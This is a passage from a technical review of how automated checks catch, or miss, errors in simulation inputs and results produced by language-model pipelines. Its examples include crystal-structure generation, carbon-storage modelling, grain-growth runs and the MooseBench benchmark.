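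Even with these safeguards, the analyst model still judges in step 4 whether the energies contradict its own specification. A computation also tests only the interpretations that the analyst proposes, so it can miss a better one.

### What the gates check

Lim and colleagues name three of the gates in step 6. The charge neutrality gate checks that the ions' charges add up to zero. The occupancy fidelity gate checks how the finished structure fills each position against the occupancies in the CIF. The polyanion connectivity gate checks that construction has left the bonds within polyanions intact. Polyanions are negatively charged groups of bonded atoms, such as carbonate. Code records the outcomes for the reviewer. Lim and colleagues do not state in the main text whether a failed gate blocks delivery by itself or only informs the review.

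Step 6 also calculates the energy above hull but doesn't reject any structure because of it. Code finds the combination of known materials that has the same overall composition and the lowest total energy. The energy above hull is how much more energy per atom the new structure has than that combination. If it is zero, no known combination is more stable. The comparison with other materials is essential because almost any solid has a negative total energy, meaning less energy than the same atoms far apart, even if it would readily turn into something else. *LacMaterial* instead takes a negative total energy as a sign that a material is stable.

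Lim and colleagues use the energy above hull only to help interpret a result, and there are good reasons not to use it as a pass-or-fail test. Jakob and colleagues note that many materials with zero energy above hull are hard to make, while some with a higher value occur in nature. The calculated energies also contain errors and normally apply at absolute zero. At temperature T and fixed volume, the stable state has the lowest E − TS, where E is energy and S is entropy, which increases with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged. Disordered crystals have many possible arrangements, so ignoring temperature underestimates their stability in particular.

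The iron-titanium oxide gives an idea of the size of this effect. If elements share a position at random in fractions f, the entropy per position is

S = −k Σ f ln f,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. With fractions of 0.65 and 0.35, this comes to 0.65k per metal atom. Metals make up two of every five atoms, so it is 0.26k per atom overall. At 1,373 kelvin, TS is then about 31 meV/atom. Any tendency of the atoms to order locally would reduce this, but a correct structure could still lie well above the hull and represent a material that is stable at that temperature. A gate that required zero would reject it. The question is also beside the point for DeMARS, because someone has already made and measured every crystal it receives.

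### One fluorine per tetrahedron

The clearest example of the analyst's contribution is RbCrO3F, a compound of rubidium, chromium, oxygen and fluorine. Each chromium atom sits inside a tetrahedron with an oxygen or fluorine atom at each of its four corners. In the CIF, two of the corners are mixed positions, each holding fluorine in half of the tetrahedra and oxygen in the rest. Filling them at random can put zero, one or two fluorine atoms on a tetrahedron.

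The charges favor one. Chromium has a charge of +6 here, oxygen −2 and fluorine −1.

| Fluorine atoms in the tetrahedron | Group | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CrO4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| 1 | CrO3F | 6 − 6 − 1 = −1 |
| 2 | CrO2F2 | 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 |

Only CrO3F balances the +1 charge of a rubidium ion. The analyst proposed that every tetrahedron contains exactly one fluorine atom, based on this charge balance and a mention of the CrO3F family in the citation stored in the CIF. The custom engine then built structures that follow this rule, choosing at random which of the two mixed corners holds the fluorine.

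Without the rule, 18 of the 48 tetrahedra came out wrong. Because the total amount of fluorine was right, nine of them must have had none and nine must have had two. Their charges average −1, so the crystal is still neutral, and fluorine still fills half of the mixed positions. A check on total charge or average occupancy would therefore accept this structure, as would a connectivity check that only counted four neighbors around each chromium atom. None of these checks tests how the fluorine is shared among the tetrahedra, so they cannot replace the analyst's judgment.

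The energies do distinguish the two structures. Lim and colleagues report that the rule lowered the energy of the final structure by 34 meV/atom and narrowed the spread among candidates from 12 to 0.7 meV/atom. The significance of these figures depends on the accuracy of the potential. *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (2026) compared universal potentials with DFT and found some errors of 3–22 meV/atom in ranking low-energy structures. DFT results vary too. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) compared three DFT databases of ordered alloys and found differences below 6–8 meV/atom for half the structures, although a minority with much larger differences raised the average to 16–30 meV/atom. Those materials are unlike RbCrO3F, so the figures are only a rough guide, but 34 meV/atom is larger than most of these errors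 and differences.

Temperature is unlikely to reverse the result either. Random filling allows more arrangements than the rule does, which adds entropy of k ln 2 for every six atoms, or 0.12k per atom. Antypov and colleagues equate each k of entropy per atom to 26 meV/atom at 300 kelvin, so the extra entropy lowers the free energy of random filling by about 3 meV/atom, less than a tenth of the energy difference.

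The calculation therefore gives good evidence that one fluorine per tetrahedron is more stable than random filling. It compared only those two rules, so another could be more stable still. It also doesn't show directly what the real crystal contains, because crystals can keep a less stable arrangement that formed as they grew. Settling that would take a measurement sensitive to individual bonds. The analyst also had help from the citation, and a file without such a hint would be a harder test of the analyst's chemistry.

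### The test on 100 files

To test DeMARS without human intervention, Lim and colleagues randomly selected 100 new disordered structures from the ICSD. They included only compounds with two to five elements, no more than 40 listed positions, and nontrivial disorder. The program processed all 100 structures. People then inspected the results and judged 93 to be chemically reasonable and consistent with the reported disorder.

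In six of the seven failures, the X-ray diffraction pattern calculated from the faulty structure still agreed qualitatively with that of the original. Lim and colleagues mention this in the program's favor, but it also means that a gate requiring only qualitative agreement would have accepted all six. Diffraction mainly reflects average positions, so a structure with the right averages but the wrong local arrangement can produce a similar pattern. Oxide and fluoride ions are especially hard to tell apart with X-rays because they have the same number of electrons.

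The actual gates' decisions matter more to a user, but the article's main text does not report how many of the seven failures they caught or how many of the 93 good structures they rejected. If the gates and the reviewer flagged all seven failures and nothing else, a user would receive 93 good structures and seven failure notices. If they flagged nothing, 7% of the delivered structures would be failures that the user was not warned about. The test therefore measures how well DeMARS builds structures, but gives neither a detection rate nor a false rejection rate.

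The main text also does not establish that DeMARS detects its own failures, as Lim and colleagues expect of a mature agentic program. The team has released the program's code and its outputs for all 100 files, so others could work out the missing numbers by comparing the gate results in those outputs with the human verdicts.

The main text also doesn't describe any of the seven failures individually or give numbers for repeated runs. Lim and colleagues say only that the same input may not always lead to the same decision, so the score of 93 could change if they ran the same files again.

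A second test measured what custom construction adds. Lim and colleagues switched off the custom engine and the analyst's ability to repair incomplete files, then processed the 100 files again. The number of successes fell from 93 to 86, so general-purpose enumeration was enough for most of the sample. The seven new failures were all among the 12 files for which DeMARS had used the custom engine.

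The 86 successes do not show what a program could achieve without a language model. As Lim and colleagues describe the test, it removed two of the analyst's options but left its other decisions in place, such as which positions to treat as mutually exclusive. Separating the model's contribution from the code's would require another run that used fixed rules to write every specification.

### A stronger model with a simple prompt

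Lim and colleagues tested whether a more capable model could do the task without much of this machinery. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI running in the company's coding harness, Codex, a simple description of the task and none of the instructions or experience built into DeMARS. It captured the main chemical features but missed some details that DeMARS handles. They conclude that details such as limits on the distances between atoms still have to be learned through execution and checked.

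The main text gives no score for this comparison, so the size of the gap is unknown. The two systems also used different models, and DeMARS had its own tools, rules and gates. Running GPT-6 Astra inside DeMARS would show how much the stronger model adds, and giving it the same gates in Codex would show how many of its mistakes it could correct once the gates flagged them.

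## Kinds of test and what each misses

A gate can flag a mistake only if the mistake affects one of its tests. Each test compares two things, such as an input and a permitted range or a result and a physical law, and misses any error that leaves that comparison unchanged. For RbCrO3F, tetrahedra with the wrong number of fluorine atoms would have passed checks on both total charge and average occupancy, and only the energies distinguished the two structures. Simulations of heat, fluids and rock have the same problem.

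For the metal rod, the main kinds of test might look like this.

| Kind of test | Applied to the rod | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and admissibility | The file gives a conductivity, and it is positive | A conductivity of 40 instead of 50 |
| Conservation law | Heat entering equals heat leaving | No heat loss to the air |
| Known solution | The solver gives 60 °C at the end of a standard rod | A wrong value in the user's own file |
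| Convergence | The error shrinks at the expected rate on finer meshes | A wrong equation, solved accurately |
| Metamorphic relation | Making the heater and the air 10 degrees hotter makes the whole rod 10 degrees hotter | No heat loss to the air |
| Reference run | The temperatures match those of an earlier, accepted run | A mistake that both runs share |

### Checking the input file

Checks on the input take little compute because they run before the solver. Schema validation checks the form of the file. An admissibility check then tests whether the values are physically and numerically possible, individually and together. In their GEOS system, Taverniers and colleagues check, for instance, that an injection well's pressure is above that of the surrounding rock and below the pressure estimated to fracture it. Some combinations fail even though each part is valid. In the version of GEOS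 they used, a file that combined an internal well with a fault created during the run passed schema validation, but the simulation stopped before the first time step. Their system now detects this conflict and refers the request to a person before the language model writes anything.

They switched off these early checks to find out how much depends on them. They then planted seven defects, one at a time, in a working file for a simulation of fluid flow and rock deformation, and ran each version.

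| Planted defect | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Negative stiffness | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Poisson's ratio of 0.95 (the physical limit is 0.5) | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Reference to a region that does not exist | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Mineral grains easier to compress than the rock they form | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Porosity of 1.8, or 180% empty space | Run finished, physics checks failed |
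| Negative density of the solid rock | Run finished, physics checks passed |
| Caprock as permeable as the storage rock | Run finished, physics checks passed |

GEOS itself stopped the runs for four of the seven defects. The other three runs finished, and the physics checks caught the defect in one of them. They missed the negative solid density because the density check on the results covers only the fluid. An input check that requires a positive solid density easily catches this defect.

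The error in the caprock, the layer that should seal the carbon dioxide in, is harder to catch. The defect gave the caprock a permeability that is normal for rock but wrong for that layer, and the output matched that of the correct file over the simulated period. Catching the error requires comparing each layer's permeability with the request. One of the system's existing checks is too loose to do this, because it passes if at least one permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value.

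Taverniers and colleagues tested the physics checks by feeding altered numbers straight into them. The checks caught all 15 violations and did not flag the unaltered numbers. This experiment ensured that each violation reached the check designed for it, but a defect in an input file may never change any of the quantities the checks read.

### Laws that every correct result obeys

A conservation law is an invariant, a property that every correct result must have. A carbon dioxide problem during the development of the GEOS system shows the main weakness of checking invariants.

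The request was to inject 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days and then to monitor the site without injection until day 3,650. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total should have been

2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg.

The generated input files instead used 10 or 5 kilograms per second and went on injecting. At the higher rate, injection through to day 3,650 would put about 3.15 billion kilograms into the ground, 12.5 times the requested amount. The mass balance check passed all the same. If M is the stored mass and r the injection rate in the input file, the check tests whether

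M(t) − M(0) = ∫ r dt.

A wrong rate changes both sides of the equation equally. The equation does not include the requested total of 252,288,000 kg, so the check cannot detect a result that differs from it.

Taverniers and colleagues then had code write the injection schedule. They also added fidelity checks that the stored mass is within 1% of the requested total when injection is due to stop, and that it then stays constant to within 1% of that total. Five new runs from the same description all passed, with mismatches below one part in a million. These runs confirm the repair, but they don't indicate how many similar errors remain, because the team already knew which error to look for.

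A program can satisfy several invariants and still give the wrong answer. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rules to Tools* with a program that rotates a field, a quantity that varies with direction. They deliberately transposed the rotation matrix, so the program turned the field by the right angle in the wrong direction. The faulty program still passed three sensible checks: a rotation by zero changed nothing, a rotation followed by its inverse canceled out, and lengths stayed the same. Only comparing the rotated field with independently calculated values exposed the fault.

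### Falsification tests in AutoMOOSE

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) turns a request in ordinary language into a MOOSE simulation of how a metal's microscopic structure changes. A component called the Skeptic then applies tests that could falsify the result, most of them based on physical laws. A run counts as credible only if it passes every test that applies.

Most of the tests concern grain growth. A piece of metal consists of many small crystals, or grains. When it is hot, some grains grow and others vanish, so the number of grains N falls. The Skeptic requires the following:

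- The run reaches the requested end time.
- It starts with the requested number of grains.
- The number of grains never shows a sustained rise.
- The count follows the law 1/N(t) − 1/N(0) = kt, where k is a positive constant. A straight-line fit must have an R² of at least 0.90 (1 would be a perfect fit).
- Across runs at several temperatures, k increases with temperature T, and ln k plotted against 1/T gives a straight line.

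For alloys that separate into two phases, the tests are closer to exact laws. In an iron-chromium simulation, total chromium may drift by no more than ten parts per million, the free energy must fall, and the two phases must approach their known equilibrium compositions. In the one reported run, total chromium drifted by about six parts per million, and the final extremes were 23.9% and 82.6% chromium, compared with equilibrium values of 23.6% and 82.3%.

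In the main trial, AutoMOOSE wrote a readable input file for all 25 grain-growth tasks. In 19 the simulation finished and the grains grew, and 15 of those also met the requirements on k and R². The Skeptic judged the same 15 credible. This agreement adds little evidence because the scoring and the Skeptic share their main criteria, including the threshold of 0.90, although Manna and colleagues call it independent corroboration.

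That threshold may have rejected sound results. The four runs that finished but did not count as credible were only marginally below it. Manna and colleagues also ran input files written by people, which gave an R² of 0.75 at 450 kelvin and 0.80 at 600 kelvin, so the Skeptic would have rejected both. Each of these runs started with 15 grains, and the one at 450 kelvin ended with 13. A count that changes in so few steps fits a straight line poorly even when nothing is wrong.

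A faulty run can also pass the growth-law test, because the law constrains the shape of the curve but not the speed of growth. Four tasks used placeholder constants instead of copper's, which made the grain boundaries orders of magnitude too mobile. According to the results table, three of the four still met the R² requirement and all four had a positive k. They failed because they did not finish. (Elsewhere the paper states that the solver broke down before time advanced at all, which is hard to reconcile with the table.) The test across temperatures would not help if the error multiplied every k by the same factor, because the line of ln k would shift up or down but stay straight. Comparing the constants in the input file with copper's would catch the mistake before the run.

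The slope of that line does give the activation energy, which can be compared with the value the user specified at the start. With 15 grains and four temperatures, AutoMOOSE recovered 0.296 electronvolts instead of 0.23, an error of 29%. A campaign of 1,000 simulations, extrapolated to larger systems, gave 0.228. The 29% error mostly reflects the small number of grains, so a check with a tight tolerance would have rejected a valid sweep.

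### Problems with known answers

Testing a solver on a problem with an exact solution avoids these ambiguities, but many available solutions leave part of the equation untested. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, gives the example of fluid between a fixed plate and a moving one. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the viscous diffusion term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A solver could get the size of that term wrong and still give the right velocities. The rod test has the same weakness because the temperature falls linearly along the rod.

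The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by working backward. The tester picks an answer first and then works out which problem it solves. For the rod, the equation with a heat source is −50 T″ = s, where T″ is the second derivative of temperature along the rod and s is the heat generated per cubic meter. The tester might choose

T(x) = 100 − 40x + 10 sin²(πx),

which is the original straight line plus a bump in the middle. Differentiating twice gives the source that would produce it,

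s(x) = −1,000π² cos(2πx).

The bump and its slope are zero at the two ends, so the boundary conditions don't change. The tester gives the solver this source and compares the solver's temperatures with the chosen formula. No real rod heats itself in this pattern, but the test concerns only the mathematics. Roy recommends smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, chosen so that every term of the equation contributes.

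In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Pautz applied the method to Attila, a Los Alamos National Laboratory program that simulates how radiation travels through materials. It exposed mistakes in the routines that read the input, a division by zero and mishandled boundary data. It also produced a false alarm. Pautz had at first supplied the manufactured source as simple point values, which changed how fast the errors shrank even though the solver was sound. The errors shrank at the expected rate once Pautz weighted the source as the finite element method requires.

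Manufactured solutions take work to set up. The solver has to accept arbitrary sources, and every option that changes the equations needs a new derivation. In 2004, Roy described solutions with abrupt jumps, such as shock waves, as an open research issue. Language models can now do some of the algebra. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that writes code for manufactured solutions and their sources, then calls tools to run the tests.

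### Refining the mesh

Comparing a program's output with a known answer shows how large the error is, but not whether a correct program would make the same error. Every finite element solution is approximate, so an error of 0.04 degrees could come from a bug or from a coarse mesh. Roy therefore ranks tests of a solver by rigor. The least rigorous is an expert's judgment that the output looks right. Next is measuring the error, then checking that it shrinks as the mesh gets finer. The most rigorous is checking that it shrinks at the expected rate.

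That rate is the order of accuracy, p. For elements of size h, the error is roughly proportional to h^p once the mesh is fine enough. If one mesh is r times coarser than another, the observed order is

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r.

Suppose a solver uses a second-order method, so halving the elements should divide the error by four. Two versions of the program give these errors:

| Element size | Version A | Version B |
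|---|---|---|
| h | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| h/2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| h/4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Observed order | ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 | ln 2 / ln 2 = 1 |

Both versions converge on the right answer, so someone who checked only that the errors shrink would accept both. The observed order of 1 shows that version B has a fault. *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) reports a similar case in a program for electromagnetic calculations. With one of the four planted errors, the solution still converged, but only at first order, and this slow rate revealed the error.

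Salari and Knupp (2000) state in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Their blind tests also include mistakes it cannot expose. Roy adds that it generally misses mistakes that only make a program slow or prone to breaking down.

A mesh-refinement test is easy to misread when the error has more than one source. Taverniers and colleagues compared GEOS with an exact formula for a water-filled column under load. Doubling the number of cells from 40 to 80 reduced the largest pressure error only from 1.05% to 0.99%, because the time steps caused most of the error. Cutting the maximum time step to a quarter then reduced the error to 0.33%. The observed order of about 0.1 from refining the mesh alone could be mistaken for a serious fault, but it was little evidence about the mesh.

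When nobody knows the answer, testers can use the differences between runs. Suppose a solver calculates the steady temperature at one point in a part more complicated than the rod. On three meshes, each twice as fine as the last, it gives 60.16, 60.04 and 60.01 °C. The differences are 0.12 and 0.03, a ratio of four, so the observed order is 2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) checked its solvers both this way and with manufactured solutions, and measured an order of 2.00 for flow through a porous material.

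Suppose a language model wrote the wrong conductivity into the input file, and the exact answer to the resulting equations is 55 °C. The solver gives 55.16, 55.04 and 55.01, with the same differences and observed order as before. Refining the mesh brings the result closer to 55 °C, which is five degrees from the answer the user wanted. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), on a program for simulating plasmas, describes such a test as checking only the chosen equations. Finding the wrong conductivity requires a fidelity check that reads the equations and parameters back out of the input file.

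### Changing the input and predicting the effect

Another way to test a program without knowing the right output is to change its input and predict how the output should respond. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The predicted connection is called a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026) defines it formally as a requirement that if two inputs x and y are related in some way, the program's outputs P(x) and P(y) must be related in a corresponding way. Once testers have written down the relation, they can use it to check any number of input pairs.

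For the rod, doubling the rate of heat loss to the air should make the right end cooler. The exact temperature would drop from 60 to 46.7 °C, but the tester only needs to know that it should drop. If the pipeline leaves the heat loss out of its input file, it reports 100 °C both times and fails the test. This relation catches the silent failure that an energy balance accepts. It misses a conductivity of 40 instead of 50, because the end still cools, from 55.6 to 42.9 °C.

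When a language model writes the input file, the tester has to change the request and rerun the whole pipeline, because editing the finished file would bypass the step under test. The model may make a different choice on the second run. If the expected relation between the two results fails, that is still a valid warning, but the error could be in either run.

The relation can be wrong too. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that testers usually guess relations, extract them from data or collect them from crowds, so nobody can be sure that they hold. It treats mathematical optimization as a rare exception because optimization theory provides proven relations. Physics also provides many, but they often hold only under certain conditions. For example, doubling the temperature difference between the heater and the air doubles the temperature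 differences along the rod only if the conductivity and the heat-loss rate do not vary with temperature.

A correct program must satisfy every relation, as *Gimitest* stresses, but a program that satisfies them all can still be wrong. Testers therefore need a way to measure whether a set of relations is good enough. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) builds such a measure from deliberately altered programs, and limits its claims to small programs that return a single number.

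### Comparing with another run

A trusted earlier run can expose errors that break no physical law. Taverniers and colleagues took a simulation of carbon dioxide injection into faulted rock and changed only its numerical settings. They made the first time step a thousand times longer and switched off a safeguard that damps the solver's corrections. The run finished and passed every physics check. They then compared it with the original, the baseline, using

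d = ‖Δq − Δq_baseline‖ / ‖Δq_baseline‖,

where Δq is the change in pressure, stress or displacement since the start. (A minimum value for the denominator prevents division by almost nothing.) The largest difference was 8.57%, well over their limit of 1%. The system's repair procedure never started, because the checks that could trigger it had all passed.

This measures disagreement with the baseline, which may itself be inaccurate. Taverniers and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established numerical convergence for this case. The long time step is the more likely cause, but a refinement study would have to confirm that.

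References can also disagree for reasons unrelated to a language model. The same team reran an expert's GEOS file for a published benchmark, which follows stored carbon dioxide for 1,000 years, and compared seven quantities with an official submission called geos1. One differed by 1.6% over the whole period, and the other six differed by 50% to 168%. The rerun ended with more than twice the reference amount of dissolved carbon dioxide in one region. Both simulations used the same grid, but the team calculated its totals from saved snapshots, while the reference totals were calculated during the run. A gate based on this comparison would have rejected an expert's work, even though it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which simulation is at fault.

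Random starting conditions also make it hard to set a tolerance. Grain growth rates from AutoMOOSE were within 0.5% of those from the human-written files at 450 kelvin, but differed by 22% to 26% at higher temperatures. Manna and colleagues attribute this to different initial arrangements of grains. A tolerance wide enough to accept such differences would also accept a moderate error in the material constants. Averaging over many starting arrangements would permit a tighter tolerance, but would require more runs.

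Agreement between two programs is not conclusive either. Roy warns against verifying a program by comparing it with an unverified one, especially since new programs often reuse algorithms from older ones and so contain the same mistakes.

### Written rules, executable checks and real faults

Developers can give a model any of these tests as a written rule or as a program it can run. *Rules to Tools* compares the two on tasks from SciCode, a collection of scientific programming problems. In each attempt, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried to repair a program that had failed. In both groups of attempts, it had the same written checks, including the test inputs and tolerances, and could write and run Python code. In one group, it could also call a finished program that performed the checks. Separate tests, hidden from the model, determined whether the repair had worked.

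| Set of tasks | Written checks only | Executable checks as well | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 tasks | 13/16 | 15/16 | −12.5 to 43.75 points |
| 7 further tasks | 13/14 | 14/14 | 0 to 21.43 points |
| Both sets | 26/30 | 29/30 | Not given |

A difference of three repairs in 30 is weak evidence that either form of check is better. The first interval runs from a modest harm to a large benefit. The second has a lower limit of zero only because no task in that set happened to favor written checks. Each task had two attempts per group, and the groups tied on 11 of the 15 tasks. Three of the other four favored executable checks. If the two forms were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. A single task accounts for the whole difference in the first set.

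On 12 further SciCode tasks in the paper, each group succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts. The executable version did better on five tasks, with 7 successes in 10 attempts against 3, but Ning and colleagues had used those tasks while developing their checks, which makes them a favorable setting for it. So there is no firm evidence that a model able to write its own test code repairs more programs when given finished test code. The experiment also leaves open how much the checks themselves help, because no group worked without them.

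Its most useful result for designing gates is that the checks caught planted faults but missed most real ones. For the seven further tasks, Ning and colleagues planted one fault per task, each aimed at a particular check, and the checks caught all seven. Of the seven programs that had failed without a planted fault, the same checks flagged one. In the first set they flagged two of eight. The checks raised no false alarms on correct programs that the team had kept aside, but most of the real faults lay in parts of the programs that no check examined. In the task that accounted for the whole difference in the first set, the original program passed all five of its checks, and the model found the faulty code with its own tests.

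Seven programs are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, but the difference between detecting seven out of seven and one out of seven matters a great deal to a user. Suppose 20% of a pipeline's results are wrong and its gate never rejects a correct one. If the gate detects every wrong result, none reach the user, but if it detects only one in seven, about 18% of the delivered results are wrong, compared with 20% without a gate.

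## Did the run answer the question asked?

Convergence and conservation checks test a run only against its input file, so a run can pass both even if the file describes the wrong problem. In GEOS, for example, a run with the wrong injection rate passed its mass balance check. Finding such an error requires comparing the input file with the specification.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a substance diffusing through a plate that has a hole in it. Each of five input files changes one thing about the requested problem. In one, the edge of the hole absorbs the substance instead of blocking it. The others leave out a source, treat a varied material as uniform, calculate a steady state instead of a change over time, or start from the wrong distribution. All five runs converge and produce plausible pictures.

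### Reading the equations back out of the file

For MOOSE, code can make this comparison by reading the equations term by term from the input file. Suppose that an electric current also heats the metal rod, adding 2,000 watts per cubic meter throughout. If k is the conductivity, s the heat source and h the rate of heat loss to the air, the temperature T satisfies

−k T″ = s, with T(0) = 100 and −k T′(1) = h(T(1) − 20).

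The finite element method first multiplies the equation by a test function ψ, which is zero where the temperature is fixed, and integrates along the rod. After integration by parts, the problem becomes a sum:

∫ k T′ψ′ dx − ∫ s ψ dx + h(T(1) − 20)ψ(1) = 0.

The solver looks for temperatures that make the sum zero for every ψ. In a MOOSE file, the HeatConduction object supplies the first part of the sum, HeatSource the second and ConvectiveHeatFluxBC the third. Another object, DirichletBC, fixes the left end at 100 °C.

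If the file has no HeatSource object, the middle part disappears and the right end settles at 60 °C instead of 70 °C. The solver still converges, and energy balances because 2,000 watts per square meter enter the rod at the left and leave at the right.

Song and colleagues wrote a verifier that finds such omissions without running the simulation:

1. It looks up each object in a table that gives the corresponding mathematical term, and fills in the coefficients from the file's material definitions.
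2. It collects the results in a "physics contract". This lists the terms, the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem is steady or changes over time, the region and time span, and anything the verifier could not interpret.
3. It puts the contract into a standard form. For instance, two conduction objects with conductivities of 30 and 20 have the same effect as one with 50, so it adds them together.
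4. It compares this contract, item by item, with a contract for the intended problem. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.

Suppose the rod's file lacks the heat source and takes its conductivity from a tabulated function, which the verifier cannot evaluate. The comparison would look like this.

| Specification | Input file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | HeatConduction | Satisfied |
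| Conductivity of 50 | Tabulated function | Unresolved |
| Heat source of 2,000 | No such object | Violated |
| Left end at 100 °C | DirichletBC with 100 | Satisfied |
| Right end loses heat to air at 20 °C, at a rate of 50 | ConvectiveHeatFluxBC with 20 and 50 | Satisfied |
| Steady state | Steady calculation | Satisfied |

A file counts as a violation if any item is violated. It counts as satisfied only if every check succeeds and the verifier has interpreted everything in the file. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so the same file and contract always give the same verdict.

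The verifier does not check the mesh, the solver's convergence or the coordinate system. It also compares literally, so it flags a correct file that uses different units or a mirror image of the requested shape. Song and colleagues expect the method to work with other software that states equations term by term, such as FEniCS and FreeFEM. OpenFOAM does not state them this way and would need a different approach.

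### Testing the verifier itself

To test the verifier, Song and colleagues altered 220 input files written by experts. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two, and the verifier accepted them all. A simpler program that directly compared objects and parameters flagged 742 of them.

They also made 1,313 changes that altered the physics, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these at the right item. It left nine of the other 27 unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation from the remaining 18, so it accepted none of the harmful changes. When the team solved a sample of the altered files in MOOSE, all 77 rewrites left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 comparable harmful changes altered it.

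These faults were planted, though, and the SciCode experiments showed that checks can catch every planted fault and still miss most real ones. Both contracts also depend on the same lookup table, so if the table wrongly treated two objects as equivalent, the verifier would accept one in place of the other. The verifier's performance on files that language models wrote is therefore better evidence.

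### How often models pose the wrong problem

Song and colleagues built the benchmark MooseBench for this purpose. It contains 220 simulation requests about heat conduction, flow through porous rock, deformation of solids and changes in a material's microstructure. The requests describe the physics without using MOOSE's vocabulary. One of the simplest asks how a dissolved substance spreads through a membrane with a fixed concentration on each side. The largest involves three substances, each turning into the next, and needs ten terms. The reference contract for each request comes from an expert's input file.

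Each model produced one file per request. A file counted as runnable if MOOSE finished, began solving before any error appeared, or reported no error within two seconds.

| Model | Runnable | Satisfied | Unresolved only | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the request alone* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
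| *After writing its own contract* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 132 | 39 | 18 | 75 (57%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

The two groups are not directly comparable because, in the second, each model first wrote down the problem it was going to solve, and code then corrected some object and parameter names in its file. GPT-5.4's violation rate was nearly the same in both groups. GPT-6 Sol got more files to run than GPT-5.4 but had a higher violation rate, while GPT-6.1 Terra roughly halved it.

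Song and colleagues called the GPT-6 models in November 2026 at temperature zero, with reasoning effort set to "none", so the models answered without working through the problem first. GPT-5.4 had the same settings. The rates may well be lower with reasoning turned on.

Of the 180 violating files in the first group, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition (some had both). Seven had the right physics and differed only in the region or time span.

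A violation matters to a user only if it changes the answer, so Song and colleagues tried to solve the first group's files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the expert solutions at fixed points. Among the runs that finished and could be compared, 56 of the 63 files with violations produced solutions that were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 files that satisfied every check. The typical error was almost twice the size of the correct solution for files with violations and less than 0.01% for the others.

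If an error above 1% counts as wrong, the verifier caught 56 of 62 wrong files (90%) and rejected 7 of 49 correct ones (14%). These counts leave out nine files with only unresolved checks and the many runs that failed or could not be compared. One of the seven false rejections was a file that expressed the stretching of a bar as an equivalent diffusion problem. Two of the six missed errors were close to 100%, because neither the model's mesh nor the expert's was fine enough to resolve a thin layer in the solution. Catching those two would require a mesh-refinement test.

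These rates also depend on having an expert's contract, which a user with a new problem does not have.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software through its ordinary interface, found the same kind of error in OpenFOAM. Among the failed runs that computed a solution, the largest group was 20 runs in which a setting contradicted the problem statement, and 15 of those converged to a different solution. In most of the 20, the agent described the right physics in its reply but typed something else into the file. A gate therefore has to check the file itself, because the model's description of it may be wrong.

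### Repairing toward the wrong specification

In ordinary use, the model could read the request and write the contract itself, and the verifier could compare the file with that contract. Song and colleagues tested whether the verifier's report helps a model repair its file. Seven models each extracted a contract, wrote a file and had one chance to correct it. In one version, the model was told to check its own work against the request and the contract; in another, it received the verifier's report. The score, from 0 to 1, was the weighted share of checks against the expert's contract that the corrected file passed.

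The report did significantly worse than the self-check for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. It did significantly better for GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B, and there was no clear difference for the other two models.

The harm came from errors in the contracts. Suppose a model writes the rod's conductivity correctly in the file but puts 40 instead of 50 in the contract. The verifier then reports that the file should contain 40, and the model replaces the correct value with the wrong one. This pattern accounted for 28 of the 35 files that got worse after a report for GPT-5.4 mini, and 30 of 54 for GPT-5.4. Self-checks produced it in two cases for one of these models and none for the other. Running the files would not have revealed the damage, since more of GPT-5.4's files ran after a report than after a self-check (143 against 138), even though their average score was lower.

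Song and colleagues then corrected the contracts in steps, using the expert versions, and repeated the repairs.

| Contract errors corrected | GPT-5.4, self-check | GPT-5.4, report | GPT-5.4 mini, self-check | GPT-5.4 mini, report | GPT-6 Luna, self-check | GPT-6 Luna, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.763 | 0.715 |
| One-third | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.751 |
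| Two-thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.658 | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.776 |
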